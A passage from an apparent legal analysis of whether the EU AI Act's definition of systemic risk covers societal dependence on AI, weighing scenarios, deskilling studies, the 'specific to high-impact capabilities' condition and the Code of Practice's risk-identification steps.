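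That describes the early stages fairly, but later one customer's choice begins to limit another's. Suppose that 90% of hospitals buy patient-record software with a built-in model, and the software company stops maintaining the version without one because too few customers want it. A small clinic that had kept its own methods must then buy the AI version or do without support. Medical schools may likewise stop teaching skills that few hospitals still ask for, so that even a hospital that wants radiologists trained in the old way can't hire them. In both cases, an effect on the market has spread from some buyers, through their suppliers, to other buyers who never chose it. That fits the German wording well and the English wording adequately.

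Slow accumulation can therefore count as propagation once it removes alternatives for others along the value chain. The condition is not met if many users have made the same choice but each could reverse it. The Commission would need evidence that alternatives had disappeared, such as discontinued products or closed training courses, and would have to show that the spread was likely enough to be reasonably foreseeable.

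### The case for restraint

The EU adopted the AI Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to align national laws so that the internal market works. The EU has no general power to protect society from technological change. Recital 3, in the French text from the Council of the EU (2024), explains that different national rules on AI would fragment the market and reduce legal certainty for companies. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), the amending law, has the same legal basis. Courts prefer a reading that keeps a law within the power that supports it. If "society as a whole" covered every way AI might change social life, a provider could argue that the definition went beyond what Article 114 allows.

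This argument limits the broad reading rather than defeating it. Laws based on Article 114 can, and often do, protect other interests too, as long as they improve how the market works. The reference to the Union market is probably there to maintain that link to the market. If several member states passed their own laws on how providers must deal with dependence, companies would face the fragmentation that Article 114 exists to prevent. The link is weaker where the harm has little to do with trade. If a parliament leaves its judgement to a model, for example, the harm is constitutional, and the damage to the market is hard to identify.

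Legal certainty is the stronger objection. People and companies must be able to foresee what the law requires of them, and courts apply this requirement more strictly when a breach can lead to a fine, as it can here. A provider can test whether its model gives useful help with a nerve agent, but it has no comparable test for whether a society could still manage without the model. The Act also sets no threshold for when the harm from withdrawing a model becomes intolerable. Two careful companies with the same information could reach opposite conclusions, and neither could be sure of satisfying the Commission.

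Vague terms are common in regulation, however, and Article 55 requires an assessment and some mitigation. A provider would not be breaking the law merely because hospitals had come to depend on its model. It might satisfy the duty by studying how its larger customers would cope with a failure and by giving them long notice before it retires a model. A vague definition is easier to justify for a duty this limited than for a duty to prevent dependence. Even so, the Commission would struggle to defend a fine for ignoring dependence unless it had first made clear that it expected providers to consider it.

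These arguments favour reserving "society as a whole" for grave and demonstrable damage, but they do not exclude dependence from the phrase's meaning. They also make the middle reading attractive to a cautious court, because a provider can usually foresee harms such as injured patients or unlawful discrimination.

### The four scenarios

The outage harms patients and disrupts a critical sector, so public health and safety cover it, with little need for "society as a whole". That phrase would matter if the same failure injured no one but closed courts and tax offices across several countries for long enough to do serious damage.

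In the shared-error scenario, discrimination against people who took time off to care for relatives may already affect fundamental rights. If the error instead excludes a group that discrimination law does not protect, such as applicants whose qualifications have unusual names, "society as a whole" could still cover the harm. The phrase most plausibly covers damage such as exclusion from work across much of an economy.

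Whether skill loss counts as an effect on "society as a whole" is open to argument. Skill loss at a single hospital falls well short of that. If it spread across a country, it could amount to the loss of something people hold in common. The phrase can be read to cover such a loss, but nothing in recital 110 clearly supports that reading.

Transferring decisions to AI fits "society as a whole" best when the decisions belong to parliaments and governments, because the legislators named democratic processes. The housing office alone is too small a case and is better handled under the applicants' rights.

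## Is dependence a harm or a condition that makes harm worse?

"The society as a whole" may cover a country that can no longer run its hospitals without AI, but a systemic risk also requires a harm. The definition's phrase "negative effects" is broader than harm, since almost any unwelcome change is a negative effect on something, but a harm is still required.

On one view, dependence is itself a harm, because a society that can't reverse it has lost some of its freedom to decide. On another, it only makes other harms more likely or worse. Some people see nothing wrong with it, since everyone depends on electricity and hardly anyone would rather live without it. These views roughly match the broad, middle and narrow readings, although a defender of the narrow reading can think dependence is dangerous and still deny that the Act covers it.

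### Dependence as an amplifier

Suppose that a hospital's model has one chance in ten of failing for two days in any given year. While the hospital still has its paper forms and clerks, such a failure would seriously harm five patients. After it gives them up, the same failure would harm 100. If risk is probability multiplied by the number of people harmed, it rises from 0.5 to 10 patients a year, although the model is as reliable as before. (The Act speaks only of a "combination" of probability and severity, so multiplying them is one option among several.)

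This way of counting fits the Act well because it identifies victims and treats dependence as one of the sources of risk that Article 55 requires providers to assess. The Code of Practice also lists sources of risk separately from the risks themselves.

Academic writing on the subject mostly follows the same division. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) uses the Act's definition as its starting point. Drawing on 86 documents selected from 1,781 search results, it lists 13 categories of risk and 50 sources. It defines a source as a "causal or contributing factor to the harm in focus". Reliance appears only among the sources, as dependency on providers, overreliance in critical sectors, automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it), and algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations use the same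 model and so share its failures.

The taxonomy still leaves room for the broad reading. One of its 13 risk categories is "irreversible change", which covers damaging long-term changes to social structures that may be impossible to undo. A society that had lost the ability to manage without AI would fit that description. The distinction between risks and sources of risk is also unclear, since the taxonomy lists failures of governance as a risk but regulation that lags behind the technology as a source. Uuk and colleagues based this first version on a rapid review and aimed to describe what academics had written, without judging whether it was right.

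An outage on 3 September 2026 shows both the appeal of the view that dependence amplifies harm and how little anyone has measured. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at about the same time. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India. Anthropic acknowledged elevated errors, and OpenAI had marked its problem as resolved by early the next morning, Indian time. *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that some people also had trouble with Google's Gemini.

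Complaints show that many people noticed the outage, but not whether anyone lost more than an hour's work. The outage is therefore weak evidence of harm and no evidence of structural dependence, since people who can simply wait are not structurally dependent. But it is relevant to how severe the harm from an outage could be. A hospital's obvious protection is a second supplier, and a hospital that used Claude as its backup for ChatGPT might have found both unavailable that day.

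The amplifier view has a weakness that appears when the provider improves its model. Suppose the provider cuts the annual chance of failure from one in ten to one in a hundred. Reassured, the hospital gives up the last of its old methods, so a failure would now harm 500 patients instead of 100. The expected number of victims falls from ten a year to five, and the provider can report a lower risk. But the hospital is now less able to do without the model. An assessor could give extra weight to rare disasters, but would still be counting only injured patients. If something else is wrong with the hospital's position, the amplifier view can't explain it.

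### What a society loses when it can't turn back

A government might be elected on a promise to take AI out of decisions about welfare benefits. If no official still knows how to decide a claim, the government will need years to keep that promise. Even if the AI has never failed and has treated every claimant fairly, voters have lost the ability to choose how the state treats them, and they lost it before anyone was injured.

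The legal idea that best fits this loss is societal harm, as described in *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021). The paper adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. If the police use a biased facial recognition system, a person it misidentifies suffers individual harm. The same injury to many people of colour adds up to collective harm. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that everyone shares, such as living in a society that treats its citizens equally. It affects even people the system never scans, and it can't be calculated by adding up the individual injuries.

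One of Smuha's examples comes very close to societal delegation. Officials who use AI to help decide on benefits or detect tax fraud may lack the knowledge to tell whether its output is justified. This makes them less accountable for the legality of their decisions, which weakens the rule of law even for people who never claim a benefit. The problem remains when the system only makes suggestions, because an official with a large backlog will treat a thorough review as a source of delay. Individual lawsuits are unlikely to correct this. The people affected often can't find out what happened, and those who can may consider the injury too small to justify the cost of going to court.

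Recognizing societal harm also avoids double counting. A provider that listed dependence as one harm and the patients injured in an outage as another would count the same patients twice, unless dependence involved some further loss, such as lost accountability or lost choice. The broad reading therefore needs something like societal harm, because without it the provider would have nothing left to assess after counting the patients.

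One reply is that nobody has been wronged. Forty hospitals bought a better tool, the provider sold it lawfully, and patients benefited. On Feinberg's account, a setback without a wrong is not a harm. That is a fair objection to calling all dependence harmful, but it is weaker as a reading of the Act, which doesn't define harm. The legislators named major accidents among the systemic risks, and accidents can happen without anyone doing wrong.

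A more difficult reply is that losing an option may not matter if nobody wants to use it. If a country will never wish to read scans without AI, it seems to lose nothing by losing the ability to do so. If an outage or a war might one day force it to, the loss matters in proportion to the chance of that happening, and dependence again makes some later harm worse. This reply is largely right for radiology but less convincing for public decisions, because the freedom to change them has value in itself. For example, a citizen who has always voted for the governing party still loses something if the government abolishes elections.

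### Harm from lawful choices

Most choices that increase dependence on AI are lawful, which may explain why existing law seems not to cover it. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis published in April 2026 by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), builds on Smuha's work and argues that this is a general gap in EU law. Product safety law deals with injuries to users, and the law on online platforms deals mainly with illegal content. Many AI services involve neither. Each recommendation or answer influences a user only slightly, but millions of them over several years may change what a whole population believes, buys and can do for itself. Every company may have complied with the law, and no authority is responsible for the total effect.

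The analysis compares this with chemicals regulation, where the EU first regulated particular substances and isolated hazards, and only later adopted a system for the combined effects of repeated exposure to many substances. Kommerskollegium says the law on AI still handles some effects poorly, including "dependence-inducing" design, which encourages habitual use, and the erosion of people's capacity to make decisions.

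If Kommerskollegium's analysis holds for the whole AI Act, it supports the narrow reading, because dependence is the kind of lawful, cumulative effect that the analysis describes. But its section on the Act deals with the prohibited practices in Article 5, high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the transparency duties in Article 50. It does not discuss the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). Kommerskollegium mentions the duties concerning systemic risk only in a footnote, where it asserts without giving reasons that they "do not address behavioural influence on users". That claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's expectation that providers examine harmful manipulation. Kommerskollegium therefore makes a good case that the bans and the high-risk rules miss cumulative harm, but leaves open whether the definition of systemic risk covers it.

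The analysis ends with a recommendation that EU law recognise collective societal risks "as a form of systemic risk". This is weak support for the narrow reading, even though it might suggest that the law doesn't recognise them yet. The recommendation concerns digital markets in general, and the detailed proposals on systemic risk are about the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. The analysis is also chiefly about services that steer people's attention and choices, and its references to structural dependency are mostly about Europe's reliance on foreign suppliers.

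### The comparison with electricity

In the same analysis, Kommerskollegium compares AI with electricity, as an input that every industry uses. Others could use the comparison to defend dependence. A city without power for a week would be in serious danger, but few people would conclude that electrification harmed it. They could argue that people reorganise their lives around a technology because it serves them better than what they had before, and that how much they would lose without it partly reflects how much good it does.

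*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors, describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 participants. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and their reading workload fell by 44%. A clinic that gave up the tool would find fewer cancers and need many more hours of radiologists' time. Many people would find that intolerable, so the clinic might already count as structurally dependent, even if none of its radiologists had forgotten anything.

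It would be odd to call that a harm, and the example shows an ambiguity in saying that people would be worse off without a tool. They may lose a benefit the tool gave them, or they may no longer be able to do what they could do before they had it. We can distinguish the two by comparing unaided performance after withdrawal with unaided performance before adoption. If doctors return to their old level, they have lost only the tool's help. The tool has plausibly harmed their capacity only if they fall below that level.

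Even if dependence on AI is like dependence on electricity, that doesn't show that dependence is neutral. Hospitals keep emergency generators and governments regulate power grids closely because so much depends on electricity. These precautions fit the middle reading better than the narrow one. Relying on electricity also doesn't impair people's judgement. A town that relies on the grid can still work out whether its supplier charges too much or whether to build a solar plant, while a ministry that lets a model make its judgements may be unable to tell whether it should keep the model.

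### Do people lose skills they once had?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examines four centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

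Before the tool was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. After its introduction, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Measured against the doctors' earlier unaided performance, this looks like a real loss, and it appeared within months among very experienced doctors.

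There are two reasons for caution. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination before (0.062) and after (0.063). The centres also became much busier, going from 795 examinations to 1,382, after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and freed capacity for patients on the waiting list.

Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This is also puzzling, because it is below their earlier rate without AI, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have made AI look better than it was by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened. But busier clinics or different patients could also have lowered both figures, in which case some of the decline was not a loss of skill. In his review, Sánchez classes the finding as a "signal", his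 term for a result that rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations.

A trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill from using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

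| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the increase among less experienced doctors while they had the tool. Neither group ended up significantly better or worse than it began. Some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small decline.

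The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the loss may disappear some time after the tool is gone. If so, it would matter during an outage, when doctors have no time to readjust, but it would hardly show that a society had lost the ability to go back to working without AI.

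Neither study addresses the larger worry that some people will never learn to work unaided. The little evidence from endoscopy goes against this worry. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI detection later did better in their own colonoscopies than those who had learned without it. But the study covered only six endoscopists and used existing records rather than a trial.

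None of these tools is a general-purpose model. The Polish centres used ENDO-AID, an Olympus program that only detects polyps, so the AI Act's definition of systemic risk would not cover it even if the loss of skill were certain. The study is useful as an analogy, but it could understate or overstate the effect of a general-purpose model. People who use one model for many tasks might lose more of their skills, or they might vary their use enough to stay in practice.

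Evidence about general-purpose models is thinner. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers at Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to complete a basic coding task. All could search the web, and the researchers prompted half to use an AI assistant too. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%, and the AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code. This was a failure to learn something new during one task, not evidence that anyone lost a skill, so it resembles the trainee's problem more than the experienced doctor's.

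The same article describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software for more than a decade. When the software was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The software contained no AI, but the accountants lost skills they already had, over the kind of period in which a society becomes dependent. Together, these findings make skill loss reasonably foreseeable, which is the Act's test for negative effects, but they give a provider very little help in judging how severe the loss would be or how long recovery would take.

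### Harm or source in each scenario

In the outage, the hospitals' dependence is a source of harm to the patients. Treating it as a further harm would mostly count the harm to those patients twice.

In the shared-error scenario, people who have cared for relatives are excluded from work because thousands of employers use the same model. In Smuha's terms, the woman with forty rejections suffers individual harm, and everyone with a similar work history suffers collective harm. If much of the labour market becomes closed to carers, the setback to equal treatment is a societal harm. All of these harms can occur even if employers are able to give up the model. Dependence would matter only if employers discovered the error and had no other way to screen applicants, because the exclusion would then last longer.

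Skill loss could be a harm in itself, but only if people's unaided ability fell below its earlier level and could not recover within a reasonable time. The cases of the accountants and the Polish doctors give some reason to expect a fall, and the Norwegian trial some reason to expect a recovery. On present evidence, a provider has better grounds for treating skill loss as a source of danger to patients when a model fails than as a separate harm to society.

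The transfer of decisions to AI is the strongest case of dependence being a harm in itself, because officials who can't judge what they approve are no longer properly accountable, even if every decision is correct. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference, while the model alone scored 92%. Such results may tempt administrators to let AI make the decisions without a doctor.

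But delegation can cause this harm without dependence. The clerk with twelve seconds for each name is already unaccountable in practice, even if her office could go back to ranking applicants by hand next week. While that remains possible, voters or a court can end the harm by ordering a change. Once nobody in the housing service knows how to rank applicants, the service cannot carry out that order, and the dependence has become part of the harm.

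## Is dependence specific to the most advanced models?

The accountants who forgot their routine tasks had used software that contained no AI, and the Polish doctors had used a program that only detects polyps. People can evidently lose skills by relying on tools far simpler than the leading models. This weakens the case that the AI Act covers dependence, because a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.

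The narrow reading's strongest argument from the text is that dependence is not specific to the most advanced models. A provider could concede that dependence is a grave harm to society as a whole and still deny any duty to assess it, by arguing that people come to depend just as heavily on older, cheaper and narrower systems. Whether the argument succeeds depends on what "specific to" means, and the Act does not define the phrase.

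### Three meanings of "specific to"

On an exclusive meaning of "specific", the risk must be one that only the most advanced models can cause. On an added-risk meaning, less advanced models may cause it too, but frontier capabilities must make it materially greater. On a rising-risk meaning, the risk only has to tend to grow as models become more capable.

The exclusive meaning would cover only reliance on work that no less advanced system can do. This would exclude almost all dependence, since a hospital can become unable to manage without a ten-year-old scheduling program. The rising-risk meaning would include almost all dependence, because people plausibly rely more on better tools in nearly every field.

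The added-risk meaning requires comparing the newest models with earlier ones. Suppose last year's model could write a hospital's discharge letters, and a two-day failure would seriously harm 20 patients. This year's model also orders tests and allocates beds, so the same failure would seriously harm 100. If each model has a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, the expected number of patients seriously harmed each year rises from two to ten because of the new capabilities. If this year's model only wrote better letters, the number would stay at two, and the risk would not be specific to high-impact capabilities, even if every hospital in Europe used the model.

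Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, propose much the same test. They point out that older models can also support cyberattacks and disinformation, so requiring a whole category of risk to be unique to the most advanced models could exclude the dangers legislators had in mind. They ask instead whether the level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models, which fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity. Under this test, a risk that is roughly the same in older models does not count, even if it is high.

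Hacker and colleagues also consider a looser reading, under which a capability counts if the most advanced models have it, even if lesser ones do too. Producing text would then qualify. They would welcome a more open definition, but they don't think this reading is the law. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if the legislators had meant something as ordinary as writing.

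Recital 110's examples of systemic risks include discriminatory content and disinformation, which models of every generation can produce. This counts against the exclusive meaning, under which a systemic risk must be found only in the most advanced models. The recital also states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach", but this is weaker evidence, since a risk found only in the most advanced models could still grow as those models improve.

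Reading "specific" to mean that the risk rises with capability matches the recital's sentence almost word for word, but that sentence describes how systemic risks behave, not what makes a risk systemic. Heart attacks become more likely with age, but they aren't specific to the elderly. In any case, a recital can't weaken the words of an article. The Code of Practice also lists growth with capability separately from specificity, which suggests its drafters saw a difference too.

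The added-risk meaning is therefore the best of the three. The European Commission's guidelines describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models", which suggests the exclusive meaning. But that phrase comes from an introductory summary, and the Commission expects providers to examine cyber offence and manipulation, which less advanced models can also help with.

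A model's reach is a weaker reason to count dependence as a systemic risk than the recital suggests. Reliance grows with the number of users, but the definition requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities alone. Even if the Commission designated a model for its impact, that would not make dependence on it specific to those capabilities.

The condition is much easier to satisfy on the middle reading, where dependence only makes some other harm worse. Suppose a frontier model helps criminals shut down hospital computers, and lesser models could not have done so. The risk of that attack is specific to high-impact capabilities. How many patients suffer depends partly on whether staff can work without their usual systems, but the definition does not require their reliance on those systems to be specific to those capabilities. The provider would have to take their reliance into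 account even if the hospitals used twenty-year-old software.

### The moving frontier

The added-risk meaning does not specify which models to compare or when. This matters because the level that counts as high-impact rises as the field advances, and the Commission's guidelines confirm that it is not "a fixed level of capabilities". Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the rise at 14 points a year on an index that combines many benchmarks.

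Organisations tend to start relying on a model some time after its release. A cautious hospital does not reorganise its wards around a model until the price has come down, its software supplier has built the model into a product and other hospitals have tried it. By then, the model may no longer be among the most advanced.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. The decline slows from 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new to 32% a quarter after two years.

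If prices fall thirteenfold a year, work that costs a group of town halls €100,000 would cost about €7,700 after one year and less than €600 after two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five to ten times a year, but even at five times the cost would fall to €4,000 in two years. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Town halls also have to pay for integration and for staff to check the results, and those costs probably fall more slowly. Still, it is clear enough that the organisations most likely to adopt a capability in large numbers will do so after it has stopped being exceptional.

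Hacker and colleagues describe a "moving target problem" in which models lose their classification when better ones overtake them, although the risks and the way people use the models have not changed. This oversimplifies the classification rules. The compute presumption does not lapse when better models appear, because a model's training compute never shrinks. If a provider contests the presumption, the Commission considers whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". Only providers whose models the Commission has designated have the right to request a reassessment later. The provider of an ageing model could argue that Article 51 covers a model that "has" high-impact capabilities, in the present tense, and that its own no longer does. But it would be unwise to drop its assessments until the Commission accepted this argument or raised the threshold.

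The fixed threshold also covers new models that were never close to the most advanced. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year. At that rate, if frontier models used the threshold amount of 10^25 operations in one year, those of three years later would use 125 times as many. The Act would still presume that a new model trained with just over 10^25 operations was among the most advanced.

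So a model on which millions depend can stay in the class long after newer models surpass it. But the definition of the risk poses a problem. Suppose a model released in 2026 is the first that can allocate a hospital's beds. By 2029 a dozen cheap models can do the same, but the hospital still uses the old one, and its staff have forgotten how to allocate beds themselves. The provider could now argue that its model creates no more risk than an ordinary one, and that the risk is no longer specific to high-impact capabilities.

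If that argument were right, a risk would fall outside the law just as it became widespread. Providers would not have to assess whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, for example, once ordinary models could give the same help. The legislators can hardly have intended this. It makes more sense to compare a model with what was available when it came onto the market, and to keep the duty to assess the risk in force for as long as the model is in use, as the Commission's guidelines already require for systemic risks in general.

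But this solution only partly supports the broad reading, because it covers only reliance that develops around a model that was new and exceptional at its release. A hospital that first automates bed allocation in 2029, using a cheap model released that year, would become just as dependent, yet the model's provider could fairly say that it had added nothing.

Falling prices also make each model easier to replace. If a dozen models can allocate beds and a hospital can switch between them within hours, the failure of one need not close a ward. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. A hospital might therefore keep a spare model on its own computers. That would make it less dependent on one supplier, but its staff still couldn't do the work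 without some model.

### What people hand over to the newest models

The best reply to the objection is that people rely on recent models in a different way. Someone who uses a chatbot to look up a fact can go back to a search engine. But if an office of ten people gives a model thirty tasks a week that would each take a person eight hours, withdrawing the model leaves 240 hours of work a week, which would take six more full-time staff. Older models could answer questions but could not reliably carry out long jobs on their own. If only recent models can, this kind of dependence is specific to high-impact capabilities, at least while those capabilities are new.

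Much everyday use of AI is still of an older kind, such as asking for advice or information. In OpenAI data reported by Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, practical advice was the largest category of consumer requests, at 28.1%, and coding help made up 4.6%. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports that about one consumer message in five was a request for information. A person who always follows a model's advice has in a sense handed over a decision, but a model well behind the frontier could give most of that advice.

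The pattern is different at work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, an OpenAI tool that can inspect files, run commands and complete multi-step tasks. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest outside software development, the tool's original market. Over the same period, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The study comes largely from OpenAI, which sells the tool, and the nearly tenfold rise may have started from a very small share, but the study is still good evidence that people have begun to delegate jobs they used to do themselves.

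It is weaker evidence that they need the best models to do so. The most relevant figures on that question come from OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), which covers business customers' use of its large reasoning models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that weekly requests to these models per active user grew 3.5-fold between April and November, while requests to all models grew 1.4-fold. The frontier models' share of requests therefore rose by a factor of 2.5. If they received a fifth of requests in April, they would have received half in November.

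So businesses seem to want the additional capability. OpenAI also compared 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and sales, to see whether use of frontier models grew faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on a benchmark of professional tasks. It did, but the correlation was only 0.34, which could easily be due to chance with so few departments. Some requests to frontier models may also be simple questions that a cheaper model could have answered. None of these studies tested frontier and older models on the same jobs to see which jobs people could safely stop doing themselves, which would be necessary to satisfy the added-risk meaning.

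Anthropic's experience with its own staff suggests what happens when the models are good enough. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Their position is rather like that of the housing clerk with twelve seconds for each name, although they have far more expertise and much better tools. An AI developer is also a very unusual workplace, so this is better evidence of what frontier models make possible than of what most organisations do.

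The evidence for a wider range of companies is less precise. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 businesses that use its model Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. A company that has redesigned its jobs this way would have to redesign them again to stop using the model, which would be expensive even if no one had lost a skill.

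Delegation will not stay limited to the most advanced models either. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarised an estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. If such agents can do the jobs people delegate today, dependence on them, like dependence on chatbots, will not be specific to the most advanced models. Frontier models will then differ only in what else people can delegate to them.

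The provider of a new leading model could still assess the dependence that this model adds, which is narrower than dependence as a whole. It would ask which jobs and decisions customers can hand over to this model that they could not hand over to earlier ones, and whether they could take them back. The provider can test the first point before release, but the second requires information from customers, most of which becomes available only after they have reorganised their work.

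### Which scenarios meet the condition?

The transfer of decisions has the strongest claim to being specific to the most advanced models, but only for some decisions. A fairly simple program could rank the housing clerk's two hundred applicants, so that case fails on the added-risk meaning. The claim is stronger for an agent that investigates each applicant's circumstances, weighs the evidence and writes a reasoned decision, or for a model that drafts legislation for a minister who can no longer judge the draft. Recital 110 supports this distinction because it lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the factors that influence systemic risk.

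In the outage, the answer depends on which tasks the hospitals have stopped doing themselves. Older models can easily write discharge letters, but they may not be able to order tests and allocate beds for a whole region. If they can't, the additional danger to patients is specific to high-impact capabilities. If the outage is severe only because so many hospitals use the same model, the cause is the model's reach, and the condition is not met.

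Present evidence mostly does not show that skill loss is specific to the most advanced models, because the known cases involve narrow or older tools. A program that only reads scans can deprive a trainee radiologist of the chance to learn. The case for a specific link to advanced models is stronger where agents take over the junior work through which people learn a profession. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic was hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions as its use of agents expanded. If that spread across a profession, frontier capabilities could reduce the supply of future experts in a way that older tools did not. So far this is a reasonable inference from one unusual company, and Wilmers and colleagues did not measure anyone's skills.

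Shared error is the least specific to the most advanced models. A model of any generation can undervalue applicants with gaps in their work history, and a more advanced one may well do so less often. The harm comes from thousands of employers using the same model. A provider would have to assess it under this element only if the new model's abilities led employers to stop checking its choices, letting through errors that recruiters used to catch.

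## What does the Code of Practice ask providers to assess?

A provider unsure whether it must assess dependence on a new model will probably look first at the Code of Practice, which turns the Act's long definition of systemic risk into a series of steps. Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet their duties. The European Commission publishes the Code as three separately authored chapters, and only the safety and security chapter concerns systemic risk.

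In that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires every signatory to assess four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. It also requires each signatory to search for other systemic risks, including risks to "society as a whole". People often describe the chapter as covering only the four specified risks, which fits a draft from March 2025 much better than the final version from July 2025.

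### The open search

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must identify the four specified risks and any others it finds through a three-step search. It first lists risks that could stem from its model and be systemic, then analyses their nature and sources, and finally decides which are systemic risks stemming from the model. The *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, describes the search as starting from the types of risk in Appendix 1.1.

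Those types are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix repeats this list from the definition but adds that the types are "distinct but in some cases overlapping". For signatories, that supports treating "society as a whole" as a separate item rather than a summary of the other four.

When the provider draws up the list, it must consider what it learns from monitoring the model after release, from serious incidents and near misses, and from research and market information. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Act's scientific panel, and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. If the AI Office published a warning about hospitals that can no longer work without AI, signatories would have to take it into account. They don't automatically have to consider the November 2026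 statement by the Commission's ethics and science advisers, because those advisers are not the scientific panel.

Signatories must also draw on a list of examples, and five of them come close to dependence. "Critical sectors or infrastructure" covers the outage scenario. Two more come from recital 110: "economic security" covers an economy whose AI a foreign supplier can cut off, and "democratic processes" covers ministers who can no longer judge the laws they propose. "Public mental health" is a weaker match. Someone who can't get through the day without talking to a chatbot depends on AI, but a country with many such people might still run its hospitals and courts without it.

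"Concentration of power" is the most interesting of the five because recital 110 doesn't mention it. If 30,000 firms can't work without one company's model, that company can raise its prices or dictate terms, and a government that relies on the same model may hesitate to regulate it. However, the appendix lists risks *to* critical sectors and democratic processes but risks *from* concentration of power, so it treats concentrated power as a cause of harm, much as the middle reading treats dependence.

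The list does not mention dependence, reliance or human agency. Its items are only examples, so a provider can't exclude dependence just because it isn't listed, but the AI Office can't point to a line that says providers must consider it.

### The nature of the risk

Appendix 1.2 helps signatories decide which of the risks on their list are systemic. It gives three essential characteristics, all from the Act's definition.

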